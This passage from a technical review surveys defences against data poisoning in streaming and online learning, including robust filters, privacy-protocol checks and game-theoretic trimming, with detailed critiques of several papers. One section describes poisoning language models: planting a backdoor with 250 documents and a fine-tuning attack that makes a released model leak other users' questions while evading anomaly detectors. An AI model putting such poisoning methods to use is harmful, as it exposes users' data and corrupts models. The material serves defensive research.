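When the goal is to estimate an average, the operator can use a limit on how much honest data vary. Suppose the honest data have variance σ² and all the attacker's items lie a distance *m* from the honest mean. They shift the overall mean by *s* = ε*m*, and the overall variance becomes

(1 − ε)(σ² + *s*²/ε).

The smaller the attacker's share of the stream, the further its items must lie from the mean to shift it by a given amount, and the more they raise the variance. In the road example, fifty phones that report 0 km/h raise the variance from 100 to about 214. If they report 40 km/h instead, the variance stays at about 100, but the mean hardly moves.

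The median works well for a single number like speed, but the variance becomes much more useful when each item consists of many numbers, such as the 384 that the DRS filter computes for each document. If each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical honest item lies about √384, or 19.6, from the centre, because many small deviations add up. An attacker can place every poisoned item at that same distance in a single direction. No item then looks unusually far out, but with ε at 5% the mean moves by almost a full standard deviation. The attack is visible in the variance in that direction, which rises to about 19 times its normal value.

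A filter can exploit this in four steps:

1. Compute the mean and find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is within the limit for honest data, stop and accept the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each item by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and discard items at random, with high-scoring items the most likely to go.
4. Repeat with the remaining data.

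As long as the variance is far above the limit, most of the excess comes from poison, so on average step 3 removes more poison than honest data. Early versions had to store the whole dataset to repeat these steps. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that needs only one pass, because each repetition uses new items from the stream. The algorithm keeps a compact description of the filters it has built so far, applies them to each arriving item, and then discards the item. Its memory grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, *d*. A full table of how the dimensions vary together would take *d*² entries, or a trillion when *d* is a million.

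If the honest variance is at most σ² in every direction and ε is small, the error is at most a constant times σ√ε, however many dimensions there are. In the road example, σ√ε is 2.2 km/h, as in the detection threshold of Tang and colleagues. The square root comes from the variance formula. In the worst case, the honest data hardly vary, so the attacker can add almost all the permitted variance. Setting (1 − ε)*s*²/ε equal to σ² gives *s* = σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), or 2.3 km/h.

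The operator has to know the limit σ². If the operator estimates it from recent traffic, an attacker can inflate the estimate first, as Rubinstein and colleagues did on the Abilene network. The proof also assumes that all items are independent draws from one fixed mixture of honest and poisoned data, so it doesn't cover honest data that drift or an attacker who waits until the algorithm has built its filters before sending poison.

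### Easy and hard regimes

Many streams train a classifier that changes slightly with each item it accepts. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied how well simple filters protect such a classifier. Their main attacker knows the filter, can insert items anywhere in the stream and wants to turn the classifier into a particular wrong one. In what they call the easy regime, the attacker needs only a few poisoned items, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. In the hard regime, the attacker cannot succeed with any number of poisoned items.

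To illustrate the difference, suppose a spam filter's only input is a score *x*, which averages +2 for spam and −2 for legitimate mail. The classifier has one weight *w* and treats an email as spam if *wx* is positive. Each training email moves *w* in the direction of *yx*, where *y* is +1 for the label "spam" and −1 for "legitimate". To reverse the classifier, an attacker needs emails with a negative *yx*, such as one labelled "spam" with a score of −0.5.

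Suppose the operator accepts emails labelled "spam" only if their scores are within a distance τ of +2, and emails labelled "legitimate" only if their scores are within τ of −2. If τ is 1, the accepted spam scores run from 1 to 3. All of them push *w* the right way, so the attack is impossible. If τ is 3, they run from −1 to 5, and the attacker can send emails with a score of −0.5 until the classifier is reversed. The attack becomes possible when τ exceeds the distance from the class centre to zero, which is 2 here. Wang and colleagues prove similar conditions for classifiers with many inputs.

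They compared three filters:

- A limit on the overall size of *x* is always in the easy regime. Tightening it slows the attack without stopping it.
- A limit on the distance from the class centre can be in either regime, as in the example.
- The Slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. It discards an item with label *y* if |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (*x* − μ_y)| exceeds a threshold, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres and μ_y is the centre for that label.

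Slab had the widest hard regime, which in the experiments included settings that kept 70% to 80% of the clean items. "Hard" means only that the attacker can't reach one chosen target, which in the experiments was the exact reverse of the clean classifier. The attacker may still be able to cause smaller errors, and the researchers left backdoors and attacks on single inputs to later work.

A weaker attacker who can insert poison only at fixed positions may still do great harm if the task is hard to learn. Wang and colleagues constructed two tasks in which the attacker adds one poisoned item for every ten clean ones and the filter limits only the size of the input. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean items in the task with one input, but can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean items in the task with 10,000 inputs, where each clean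 item carries information about only one input.

Real data showed the same pattern. When 10% of the stream was poisoned, error rates were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine inputs and highest on film reviews, where weakly defended learners made more mistakes than there were poisoned items. The best cut-offs usually kept 70% or 90% of the stream, because stricter cut-offs removed too many of the clean items that would have repaired the damage.

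All of this assumes that the filter's class centres never change and come from a clean dataset that the attacker can't touch. If the operator recomputed the centres from accepted items, an attacker could gradually shift them. In the spam example, a threshold of 1.9 is safely in the hard regime as long as the centre stays at 2, but a shift of slightly more than 0.1 would bring zero into the accepted range. By Kloft and Laskov's formula for a drifting centre, an attacker could cause that shift with slightly more than 5% of the emails labelled "spam". A threshold of 1 leaves a much larger margin but discards more honest mail.

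### The current model as the judge

A learner's current model can also serve as the baseline. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González propose a filter that discards an arriving item if the classifier assigns its label a probability below a threshold β. They present this as a way to keep out items with a harmful influence on the model, but the filter measures only how improbable the label is under the current model, not the item's influence.

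They tested it on handwritten digits with β at 0.1. An attacker who supplied 10% of the data tried to make the classifier confuse sixes and nines. Without the filter, the error rate on those two digits rose from 12% to 25%. With the filter it didn't rise, and the filter didn't affect accuracy when there was no attack. However, the attacker didn't adapt to the filter, and the researchers expect a real attacker to respond with subtler and more persistent poison. For example, the attacker could choose items with false labels to which the model assigns a probability of 11%, then use the resulting errors to introduce less plausible false labels.

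This approach assumes that the model is already reliable when filtering starts. If it isn't, the filter preserves the model's errors. For example, the model may assign a low probability to the correct label of an honest item of a new kind. The filter then rejects the item, so the model never learns from it. Collinge and colleagues acknowledge that a high β makes the learner adapt more slowly to real drift.

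Their other defence accepts every item but limits how quickly poison can affect the output. It trains two classifiers on the same stream, one with a learning rate of 0.1 and one with a rate of 0.0001, so that each item moves the slow one roughly a thousandth as far. The combined output is

λ × (fast classifier) + (1 − λ) × (slow classifier),

and the system continually adjusts λ to favour whichever classifier is doing better. In normal conditions λ was 0.92, so the fast classifier dominated. When an attack with 17% poison began, λ gradually fell to 0.08, and the slow classifier, which had barely changed, took over. After the fast classifier recovered from the attack, λ rose again.

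In the experiment, the system used 200 clean images to determine which classifier was doing better. Collinge and colleagues suggest using the latest items from the stream instead, which would remove the need for clean data, but they didn't test this. Using those items could make matters worse, because the fast classifier adapts to the poison and may therefore predict poisoned items better than the slow one. The slow classifier is also safe only from short attacks, since a long one will eventually change it too.

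### When the reference is too poisoned to use

A filter can remove the wrong items if poison makes up a large part of the data used to compute its baseline. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 phones falsely report 30 km/h and the other 700 report honest speeds around 50 km/h, so the mean is about 44 km/h. Suppose also that the operator knows exactly 300 reports are false and uses TRIM, which keeps the 700 reports that best fit the current estimate, recomputes the estimate from them and repeats.

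A poisoned report is 14 km/h from the initial mean, while an honest report of 60 is 16 away. The first round therefore discards many fast honest reports and keeps more than half of the poisoned ones. The estimate falls to about 43, which is closer to the poisoned reports. After a few rounds, TRIM keeps all 300 poisoned reports and discards 300 honest ones, and the estimate settles at about 38 km/h, much worse than the 44 the operator would have had without a filter. But if fifty phones reported 0, the same method would remove all the poisoned reports at once.

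*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in models that predict a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. The attacker balances increasing the model's error against keeping each poisoned item close enough to the clean data to avoid suspicion. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the operator uses.

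They tested TRIM, SEVER and a standard robust method on four datasets, with up to 45% of the data poisoned. SEVER, which is related to the variance filter above, looks for items that pull the model in an unusual direction. When the attacker mainly wanted to avoid detection, most of the defences left the model less accurate than it would have been with none. In a small artificial example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of the data were poisoned, even though they had given it the number of poisoned items. They suspect that beyond some share of poison, the model fits the poisoned items better than the clean ones, so a large error no longer indicates poison.

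Their alternative, BayesClean, needs no estimate of the share of poison. It fits a Bayesian linear regression to all the data, which gives every item a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ* for that prediction. The variance has two parts:

σ*² = (estimated noise in the data) + (uncertainty about the fitted line).

More data normally make the fitted line more certain, but poison that conflicts with the honest data raises the estimated noise, so σ* grows with the conflict. BayesClean discards items that lie too far from μ, measured in units of σ*. The cut-off is the same for every dataset and every level of poisoning, but the number of items it removes depends on the data.

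BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences at low levels of poison and better than most of them when levels exceeded 20% to 30%. DUTI, another defence, uses a small trusted dataset and also did well, except on house prices.

BayesClean may reject a large share of honest data. In the experiments, it rejected everything beyond 0.5σ*. The published formula compares absolute values, so it doesn't describe an exact band around μ, but a band of that width would contain only about 38% of honest items if they followed a bell curve. Such a loss might harm a model that has to learn rare cases, though a line fitted to thousands of points can tolerate it.

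The experiments also relied slightly on clean data, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scaled each dataset using the mean and standard deviation of its clean items. They leave attacks on the scaling to future work. They also shuffled the data to remove any drift. BayesClean examines a finished batch, but an operator could run it on each day's data if the clean items still follow one line with a steady amount of noise. BayesClean relies on that assumption instead of a known poison rate.

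### The known noise of a privacy protocol

A baseline can also come from outside the data. In local differential privacy, each user's device adds random errors to an answer before sending it. The server can then estimate totals without revealing any individual's answer. Because the random procedure is known, the server can also calculate what honest reports should look like as a group. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this expected pattern to detect fake users.

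In one of the protocols studied, each user chooses one item from a list, and their device sends a string of ones and zeros with one digit per item. The digit for the chosen item is 1 with probability 0.5. At the default privacy setting, every other digit is 1 with probability 0.27. With 1,024 items, an honest report contains about 276 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 14.

An attacker who wants to promote ten items skips the random procedure, puts a 1 against each of the ten and adds 1s elsewhere until the total reaches the expected number, 275 after rounding down. Each fake report looks ordinary on its own, but all of them contain exactly 275 1s, compared with only about 2.8% of honest reports. If 50,000 of a million users are fake, the server receives about 77,000 reports with that total instead of 28,000.

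The detector compares the number of reports at each total with the number expected. It then searches the suspicious reports for groups that support the same items, and discards the group whose removal makes the remaining reports fit the expected pattern best. The researchers measure its success with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where precision, P, is the share of flagged users who are really fake, and recall, R, is the share of fake users whom the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and a low value of either P or R pulls the score down. The new detector scored about 0.8 in most cases, against 0.3 for an earlier method. It took about two minutes to check a million reports.

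Li and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat the detector. If the attacker varies the number of ones from report to report so that these numbers follow the honest pattern, the detector's F1 score falls to 0. Individual fake users are then very hard to find, but the estimated item counts can still reveal the attack. After the server corrects for the random errors, each fake report adds about 3.2 votes to each of the ten promoted items, although an honest user has only one vote. The fake report also subtracts small amounts from the other items, so the sum over all items does not show the excess. The researchers therefore have the server add up only the estimated counts that are not close to zero and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds the number of users.

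This alarm takes less than a second. It was right in every test with 5% fake users. When 1% were fake, its accuracy ranged from 98% down to 50%, which is no better than guessing. It doesn't identify the fake users, so the operator has to collect the data again or try to correct the totals.

Concept drift can't make this baseline out of date, because the random errors follow the same distribution even though users' preferences may change overnight. The method assumes that attackers tamper with the random procedure. A fake user who follows the procedure but lies about the chosen item is indistinguishable from an honest one. However, such a user contributes only one vote, whereas the tampered report gives the promoted items about 32.

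### Language models as data screeners

Most streams have no such protocol, but general knowledge may help expose false labels. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, asked language models to check data from the motion sensors in phones and smartwatches. Each request contained 100 or 500 consecutive readings and a label such as "walking" or "sitting". The model's task was to judge whether the label fitted the readings and, if not, suggest the right one. The table gives the range of results over three datasets for requests without examples.

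| Model | False labels detected | Correct replacement, when detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83–97% | 13–28% |
| GPT-4 | 97–100% | 83–97% |
| Gemini | 90–97% | 16–32% |

The detection rates mean little by themselves because every label in the test was false. A program that always answered "poisoned" would have detected 100%, and the test didn't measure how many correct labels the models would reject. The replacement labels the models chose are more informative. With six activities, a random choice among the five remaining labels would be right 20% of the time. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 detected 97% of the false labels but found the right replacement for only 13%, which suggests that it rejected labels without recognising the activity. GPT-4 clearly recognised most activities.

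When the researchers included three labelled examples of each activity in the request, eighteen in total, all three models detected and corrected every false label. But these examples are a small clean reference set. An expert could carefully check so few examples, as with SAGE's twenty clean images, but they may not represent every kind of honest user.

Speed is another obstacle. On the dataset with 50 readings per second, a run of 100 readings covers two seconds of movement, and GPT-4 took 21 to 25 seconds to judge it. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate. An operator could also check only a sample of the data, or only the items that a faster filter flags as doubtful.

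An operator who uses a screener of this kind trusts the language model's training data instead of the stream. Someone may have poisoned those data too, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. To use a backdoor against a sensor stream, however, an attacker would have to poison the model's training data in advance and then also attack the stream, which is much harder than attacking the stream alone. A more likely problem is that the model's outputs don't reflect what is normal for a particular group of users. For example, the screener might keep "correcting" walking to something else when a person has an unusual gait.

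### A hundred examples among five thousand

Text gives a screener more to examine than a speed or a row of sensor readings, but poisoned text can also be reasonable. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) study a company that adapts a language model to mathematics or programming by training it on conversations the public contributes. One contributor is an attacker who wants to steal the questions the others submitted.

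The attacker contributes an ordinary question with its answer. The attacker also contributes an example in which the user asks for a question about a topic, such as matrices in linear algebra, and the reply is that same question. Training on such pairs encourages the model to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including other people's. After the company releases the model, the attacker sends it similar requests about hundreds of topics and collects the replies.

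With only 50 poisoned examples, the attacker could recover 8.84% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.38%. In another model, trained on a different dataset, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The attacker saw only the text that the models produced.

Furukawa and Oprea tried several anomaly detectors and data filters on the poisoned examples. The best, a text anomaly detector called CVDD, had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed most of the poison. By default, the experiments mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones. Flagging everything in that mix would score 0.04, so CVDD did find some signal. Its score could mean anything from catching 23 poisoned examples with no false positives to catching almost 50 and wrongly flagging about 114 benign ones.

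Anomaly detectors rely on poison looking unusual, and here it hardly does. The questions are real, the answers can be correct, and people do ask chatbots for practice questions. An operator who already knew about the attack could search for requests of this form, but would then have to decide which came from teachers and students. Even in the best case, discarding everything CVDD flags would leave about 50 poisoned examples, and the attacker more than tripled the number of stolen questions with that many.

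## Trimming as a repeated game with the attacker

An attacker who knows a filter's cut-off can place every poisoned item just inside it. The operator can tighten the cut-off, but that removes more honest data, and the attacker can move further in. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, treat this contest as a game that continues for as long as data arrive, and they aim to make the poison less harmful rather than to find it. They argue that an operator who trims mildly, but threatens to trim harshly if the data get worse, can give the attacker a reason to keep the poison mild.

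### A single round

In this model, the operator loses when poison survives trimming and when trimming discards honest data. The attacker's gain equals the operator's loss from surviving poison. Harsh poison lies far from the honest data, where it does the most harm, and mild poison lies closer. A mild cut-off lets both kinds through, while a harsh one removes both along with many honest items.

Fu and colleagues assume that harsh poison harms the operator more than a harsh cut-off does, and that both do far more harm than mild poison or a mild cut-off. Suppose the operator's losses are 10 from harsh poison, 8 from a harsh cut-off, 2 from mild poison and 1 from a mild cut-off.

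| | Mild poison | Harsh poison |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cut-off | Operator −3, attacker 2 | Operator −11, attacker 10 |
| Harsh cut-off | Operator −8, attacker 0 | Operator −8, attacker 0 |

These payoffs follow the paper's definitions. Fu and colleagues' printed table reverses the signs of the poison payoffs for harsh poison and a mild cut-off. This must be a mistake, because the attacker would then lose by attacking harshly.

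The attacker prefers harsh poison when the cut-off is mild, and does equally well with mild or harsh poison when the cut-off is harsh. The operator therefore expects harsh poison and trims harshly, losing 8 instead of the 11 it would lose by trimming mildly. Both sides would be better off if both played mildly, because the operator would lose only 3 and the attacker would gain 2.

Fu and colleagues compare the trimming game to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the standard version, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the trimming game, only the attacker is tempted to defect when the other player cooperates, because an operator facing mild poison prefers to trim mildly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls such a game a "common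 knowledge" version, because the argument holds only if the operator knows what the attacker wants.

The harsh outcome is also unstable if attacking has a cost. *Interactive Trimming* assigns no cost to attacks, but *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) does. In that second game, attacking and defending can both persist only if the attack costs no more than the damage it still does against the defence, and the defence costs no more than the damage it prevents. In the table above, poison does no damage under a harsh cut-off, so an attacker with any costs would stop. The operator would then relax the cut-off, and the attacker would return.

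Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a similar instability when the cut-off can lie at any distance. Wherever the defender fixes it, the attacker places poison just inside, and the defender then does better by moving the cut-off slightly inwards. Ou and Samavi prove that a stable pair of fixed choices almost never exists, and propose choosing the cut-off at random, with probabilities that give poison the same expected harm at every cut-off in use. For example, if there are two cut-offs and an item at the outer one does twice as much harm as an item at the inner one, the defender should use the outer cut-off half of the time, because poison placed there survives only in those rounds.

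Ou and Samavi tested this on a spam dataset of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. Choosing at random between discarding 5.8% and 15.7% of the data gave 85.6% accuracy, and choosing among three cut-offs gave 86.1%. Both beat every fixed cut-off they tried. Random cut-offs don't need the attacker's cooperation, but the defender has to know how much harm poison does at each distance. Ou and Samavi estimated this by running the attack themselves on data they already knew to be clean.

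*Interactive Trimming* avoids the instability by reducing the choice to two positions. Fu and colleagues justify this by treating any spread of poison as equivalent to a single point between those positions, but trimming affects them differently. A cut-off at the 95th percentile removes half the poison if it is split evenly between the 90th and 99th percentiles, but none if it is all at the midpoint, 94.5.

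More seriously, the payoffs contradict Fu and colleagues' definition of the inner position as the point where poison and trimming cost the operator the same amount. Poison there counts as mild and a cut-off there counts as harsh, so mild poison should cost as much as a harsh cut-off, but the payoffs assume it costs far less. If both cost 8 in the example, mutual mildness would cost the operator 9 a round and harsh trimming only 8, so the operator would have no reason to offer a truce. The rest of the argument holds only if the assumed payoffs are right and this definition is wrong.

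### When a threat keeps the attacker mild

Because the game repeats, the operator can punish a harsh attack in later rounds. This helps only if nobody knows which round is the last. In a known last round, the attacker faces no later punishment and attacks harshly. Since the attacker will do so regardless of what happened before, holding back in the second-to-last round gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

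The first of the paper's two strategies works as follows:

1. Measure the quality of the data in an initial round and use it as a benchmark.
2. Trim mildly as long as later rounds stay within a tolerance of the benchmark.
3. After the first round that doesn't, trim harshly in every round from then on.

Fu and colleagues call this tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so it forgives a player who returns to cooperation. Game theorists call the unforgiving version GRIM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described GRIM in the early 1950s and noted that it is an equilibrium when the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses more forgiving versions for players who may manipulate search results, including one in which one defection brings one retaliation.

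Noise complicates the threat, because the operator can't always tell whether the attacker has defected. Let *g* be the attacker's gain from a round of harsh play and *g* − δ the gain from a round of mild play, so that δ is what the attacker gives up by complying. Let *p* be the probability that the operator fails to notice a harsh round, and let *d* be the value today of one unit of gain in the next round. An attacker who always complies can expect a total of

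(*g* − δ)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = (*g* − δ)/(1 − *d*).

An attacker who always plays harshly gets *g* in each round until the operator notices, and nothing afterwards:

*g*(1 + *dp* + (*dp*)² + …) = *g*/(1 − *dp*).

Complying pays if the first total is larger, which rearranges to

δ < *g*(*d* − *dp*)/(1 − *dp*).

| Chance that a harsh round goes unnoticed (*p*) | Largest sacrifice the attacker will accept, with *d* = 0.9 |
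|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90*g* |
| 0.5 | 0.82*g* |
| 0.9 | 0.47*g* |
| 0.99 | 0.08*g* |
| 1 | 0 |

In the payoff example, harsh play earns the attacker 10 and mild play 2, so δ is 8. The threat works at *p* = 0.5, where the limit is 8.2, but not at *p* = 0.9, where it is 4.7. For the threat to work, the operator would need to notice at least 44% of harsh rounds, which is easier than identifying poisoned items. For *g*, Fu and colleagues use the average of the attacker's and the operator's gains from the truce, which they justify with a "symmetry axiom". But the two gains need not be equal, and an attacker would consider only its own.

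The attacker also has to be patient for the threat of harsh trimming to work. With *d* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.33*g*. If an attacker needs a false traffic jam for only ten minutes, harsh trimming by the map's operator afterwards is no deterrent.

The formula also assumes that the operator never punishes an attacker who complies. If a mild round has a 5% chance of triggering the penalty by accident, the limit at *p* = 0.9 drops from 0.47*g* to 0.24*g*, because complying no longer guarantees that the truce will continue. The truce would last 20 rounds on average, or 20 minutes on a map that updates every minute. Fu and colleagues recognise that random noise will eventually end any such truce, so they propose a second strategy.

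### The elastic rule

The elastic strategy never ends the truce. It adjusts the cut-off each round according to the measured quality of the data, with a strength *k*. In the experiments, both sides follow fixed formulas. Let *t* be the position of the cut-off and *a* the position of the poison, both in percentile points above or below a nominal threshold. Then

next *t* = *k*(*a* − 1)

next *a* = −3 + *kt*.

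The operator starts at *t* = −3 and the attacker at *a* = 1. With *k* = 0.5 and a nominal threshold at the 90th percentile, the game goes like this:

| Round | Cut-off (percentile) | Poison (percentile) | Does the poison survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0 | 91.0 | No |
| 2 | 90.0 | 85.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 87.25 | 87.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 88.0 | 85.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 87.3 | 86.0 | Yes |
| Eventually | 87.3 | 85.7 | Yes |

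The positions stop changing when *t* = −4*k*/(1 − *k*²) and *a* = −3 − 4*k*²/(1 − *k*²). With *k* = 0.5, the cut-off settles 2.7 points below the nominal threshold and the poison 4.3 points below it. With *k* = 0.1, the distances are 0.4 and 3.0 points. The poison survives in both cases because it sits below the cut-off, but it is less extreme than it would be against a fixed cut-off at the 90th percentile, where an informed attacker would put it at about the 89th.

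The attacker has no reason to follow this formula. If it ignores the operator and keeps the poison at the 88.9th percentile, the cut-off moves to 88.95 and the poison survives in every round from the second on. The poison is then more than three points further out than the formula would put it. With *k* = 0.1, the attacker can stay within about 0.1 points of the nominal threshold. This works because the operator's formula moves the cut-off in the same direction as the poison. After harsh poison in round 1, the operator relaxes the cut-off from 87 to 90, although Fu and colleagues describe the rule as a penalty for harsh play.

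The resting point is therefore not the Stackelberg equilibrium they set out to find, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other plays its best reply. *MEMSAD* (2026) proves that such an equilibrium exists in a related game, where a defender chooses a detection threshold to protect the stored memory of AI agents. The proof doesn't establish how much harm remains at the equilibrium. In tests, a combination of three detectors stopped all three attacks tried, but an attacker seeking its best reply could try other attacks.

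### A theorem about springs

Fu and colleagues also prove a theorem that doesn't match the elastic rule they tested. The theorem states that the attacker's and the operator's gains oscillate forever. Under that rule's update formulas, any departure from the resting point shrinks by a factor of *k* per round on average, so the positions converge and each side's gain per round becomes constant.

The theorem borrows from mechanics. The principle of least action says that a physical system follows the path for which a quantity called the action is stationary, meaning that tiny changes to the path leave it unchanged. Fu and colleagues adopt this as an axiom for the game. The cumulative gains of the attacker, U, and of the operator, V, take the place of positions, and rounds take the place of time. The elastic rule becomes a spring of strength *k* between them:

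L = m₁U′² + m₂V′² + ½*k*(U − V)².

Here m₁ and m₂ are constants that act like masses, one prime means a rate of change and two mean an acceleration. The action is the total of L over all rounds. The paper derives the equations

m₁U″ + *k*(U − V) = 0 and m₂V″ + *k*(U − V) = 0.

A spring pulls its two ends in opposite directions, so the signs in front of *k* should differ. They are the same in both the paper and the thesis that reprints the model, Fu (2024), *Distributed Security Enhancement from A Data Management Perspective*. With equal masses, the printed equations give no oscillation. They also don't follow from L, whose spring term should have a minus sign. As printed, L generally makes the gap between U and V grow exponentially. Correcting the signs makes the gap oscillate, though both gains can still drift up or down together. The corrected spring has no friction, so it still can't produce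 the convergence in the experiments.

The axiom is hard to justify because a player who makes a best reply maximises its own gain, which is different from making a joint quantity stationary. Fu and colleagues say that the operator doesn't need to know the masses to set the cut-off, and the compliance condition follows from ordinary sums without mechanics. The useful part of the model therefore doesn't need the physics.

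### What the experiments compared

The experiments used five datasets, ranging from Control, with 600 records, to about a million New York taxi pick-up times. The main tests grouped the records of three datasets using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They assumed that the tit-for-tat truce never ended early.

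When at most 1% of the data were poisoned, using no defence worked best, because every form of trimming did more harm than the poison. When 20% to 50% were poisoned, the new strategies clearly beat the fixed cut-offs, and the elastic rule with *k* = 0.5 generally did best.

This can happen in the road example. Suppose the server discards speeds above the 87.3rd percentile of the honest reports, and the fifty phones report the 85.7th percentile, about 61 km/h. The average is then 1.6 km/h too low, because the server discards the fastest honest reports. With no filter and poison at the 99th percentile, the average would be 1.2 km/h too high. If the attacker controlled 400 of the 1,000 phones, the error would be 3.3 km/h with the filter and 9.3 km/h without it.

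Fu and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a common kind of classifier, on Control with 40% poison and a nominal threshold at the 95th percentile. Without poison, the classifier was 96.8% accurate.

| Strategy | Attacker's behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Poison at the 99th percentile | 95.5% |
| Fixed cut-off | Poison at random above the 90th percentile | 95.1% |
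| Fixed cut-off | Poison 1 point inside the cut-off | 94.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | Complies with the truce | 96.1% |
| Elastic, *k* = 0.1 | Follows the elastic formula | 95.6% |
| Elastic, *k* = 0.5 | Follows the elastic formula | 95.7% |

The differences are small. If the accuracy covers all 600 records, the gap between no defence and the weaker elastic rule is less than one record, and the gap between the best and worst strategies is about seven. The comparison is also uneven, because the attackers facing the new strategies had already agreed to use mild poison. The results show that mild poison does less harm than harsh poison, but not that the strategies would make an attacker choose mild poison.

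Trimming also removed some unusual honest records. On a credit card dataset, a method that maps similar records close together originally showed two isolated points, which the researchers interpreted as a fraudulent customer and a premium one. Each of the new strategies lost one of the two, but they preserved a small group of five points that did not appear on the map made without a defence.

Another test added random noise to the taxi data to protect privacy. The new strategies had smaller errors than an existing filter at every level of poisoning from 5% to 45%. When the privacy noise was strong, the new strategies discarded more honest data and lost accuracy. The attackers again behaved differently, and the one facing the existing filter used an attack designed to evade detection.

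### Attackers who break the truce

One experiment did allow the attacker to deviate. With 20% poison in Control, it placed each poisoned item at the 99th percentile with probability *p* and otherwise at the 90th. Here, *p* is unrelated to the chance of going unnoticed.

| Probability of the 99th percentile (*p*) | Average rounds before tit-for-tat ended | Poison in the remaining data, tit-for-tat | Poison in the remaining data, elastic |
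|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 20.6 | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 13 | 18.2% | 14.4% |

Fu and colleagues describe *p* = 1 as full compliance and *p* = 0 as greed, and conclude that compliance is beneficial. By their own definition of harsh poison, the labels should be reversed. Reversing them would explain why the truce lasts longest and the most poison survives at *p* = 0, but not how the average truce could last 25 rounds in a 20-round game.

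Even with the labels swapped, the table doesn't show that an attacker does more harm with milder poison, because a surviving item at the 99th percentile does more harm than one at the 90th. If the data followed a bell curve like the one for road speeds, and we ignored the honest data lost to trimming, 22.7% poison at the 90th percentile would shift the mean by about 2.9 km/h. The smaller amounts of poison at the 99th percentile would shift it by 3.4 km/h under the elastic rule and 4.2 km/h under tit-for-tat.

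A separate table of the elastic rule's costs also seems to have its labels swapped. In games of ten rounds or more, the cost per round times the number of rounds is about 3.04 for *k* = 0.5 and 4.33 for *k* = 0.1. These totals match the distances at which the poison settles for the opposite values of *k*, which confirms that the positions converged. Correcting the labels would reverse the paper's conclusion that the stronger response has a lower cost and settles faster.

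### The clean baseline inside the rules

Neither strategy explicitly requires a clean reference set, but both rely on a measure of data quality that the operator and the attacker accept. Tit-for-tat also needs a benchmark from an initial round. If the attacker poisons that round heavily, heavy poisoning in later rounds looks normal. A clean initial round is itself a clean reference set, and concept drift can make it out of date. A change in the data caused by a spell of rain could then look like a defection and lead the operator to trim harshly and permanently.

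The deviation experiment avoided this difficulty by giving the operator information that no real operator has. Tit-for-tat ended when the share of poison in a round exceeded 1 − *p* + 0.05. To apply this test, the operator must know both that share and the attacker's *p*.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* suggests that the difficulty is fundamental for some learners. It treats poisoning as a zero-sum game, so there is no outcome that both sides prefer. The defender controls how far each new task may move the model. If an attacker can shift the data in a constant share of the tasks, no defence of this kind can guarantee that the model converges, because the shifts can look identical to real changes in the data. A truce that depends on telling attacks from real changes would have the same problem.

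The attacker must also know the rules and respond to them rationally. In Fu and colleagues' model, the attacker sees the previous round's cut-off on a public board. They leave less informed attackers to future work, as Fu does in the thesis. They also treat all the attackers as one coordinated group. If ten unrelated attackers poison the same stream, any one of them can keep all the gain from a harsh attack while sharing the punishment with the other nine.

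The threat of punishment fails against an attacker who only wants to damage the system. *Interactive Trimming* counts the harm from surviving poison as the attacker's gain, but not the loss of honest data that the operator discards. In the payoff example, a saboteur who values both would get 3 a round from the truce. Breaking it would bring 11 in the first round and 8 in every round of punishment, so the threat would encourage an attack. A defence against such an attacker can't depend on what the attacker wants. Bose and colleagues prove limits on harm that meet this requirement, because they hold for any adaptive attacker restricted to a permitted set of items.

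## Scoring contributors by their history

The trimming strategies do not distinguish between contributors. But many operators know which account or device sent each item, and that record can expose an attacker whose individual reports all look normal.

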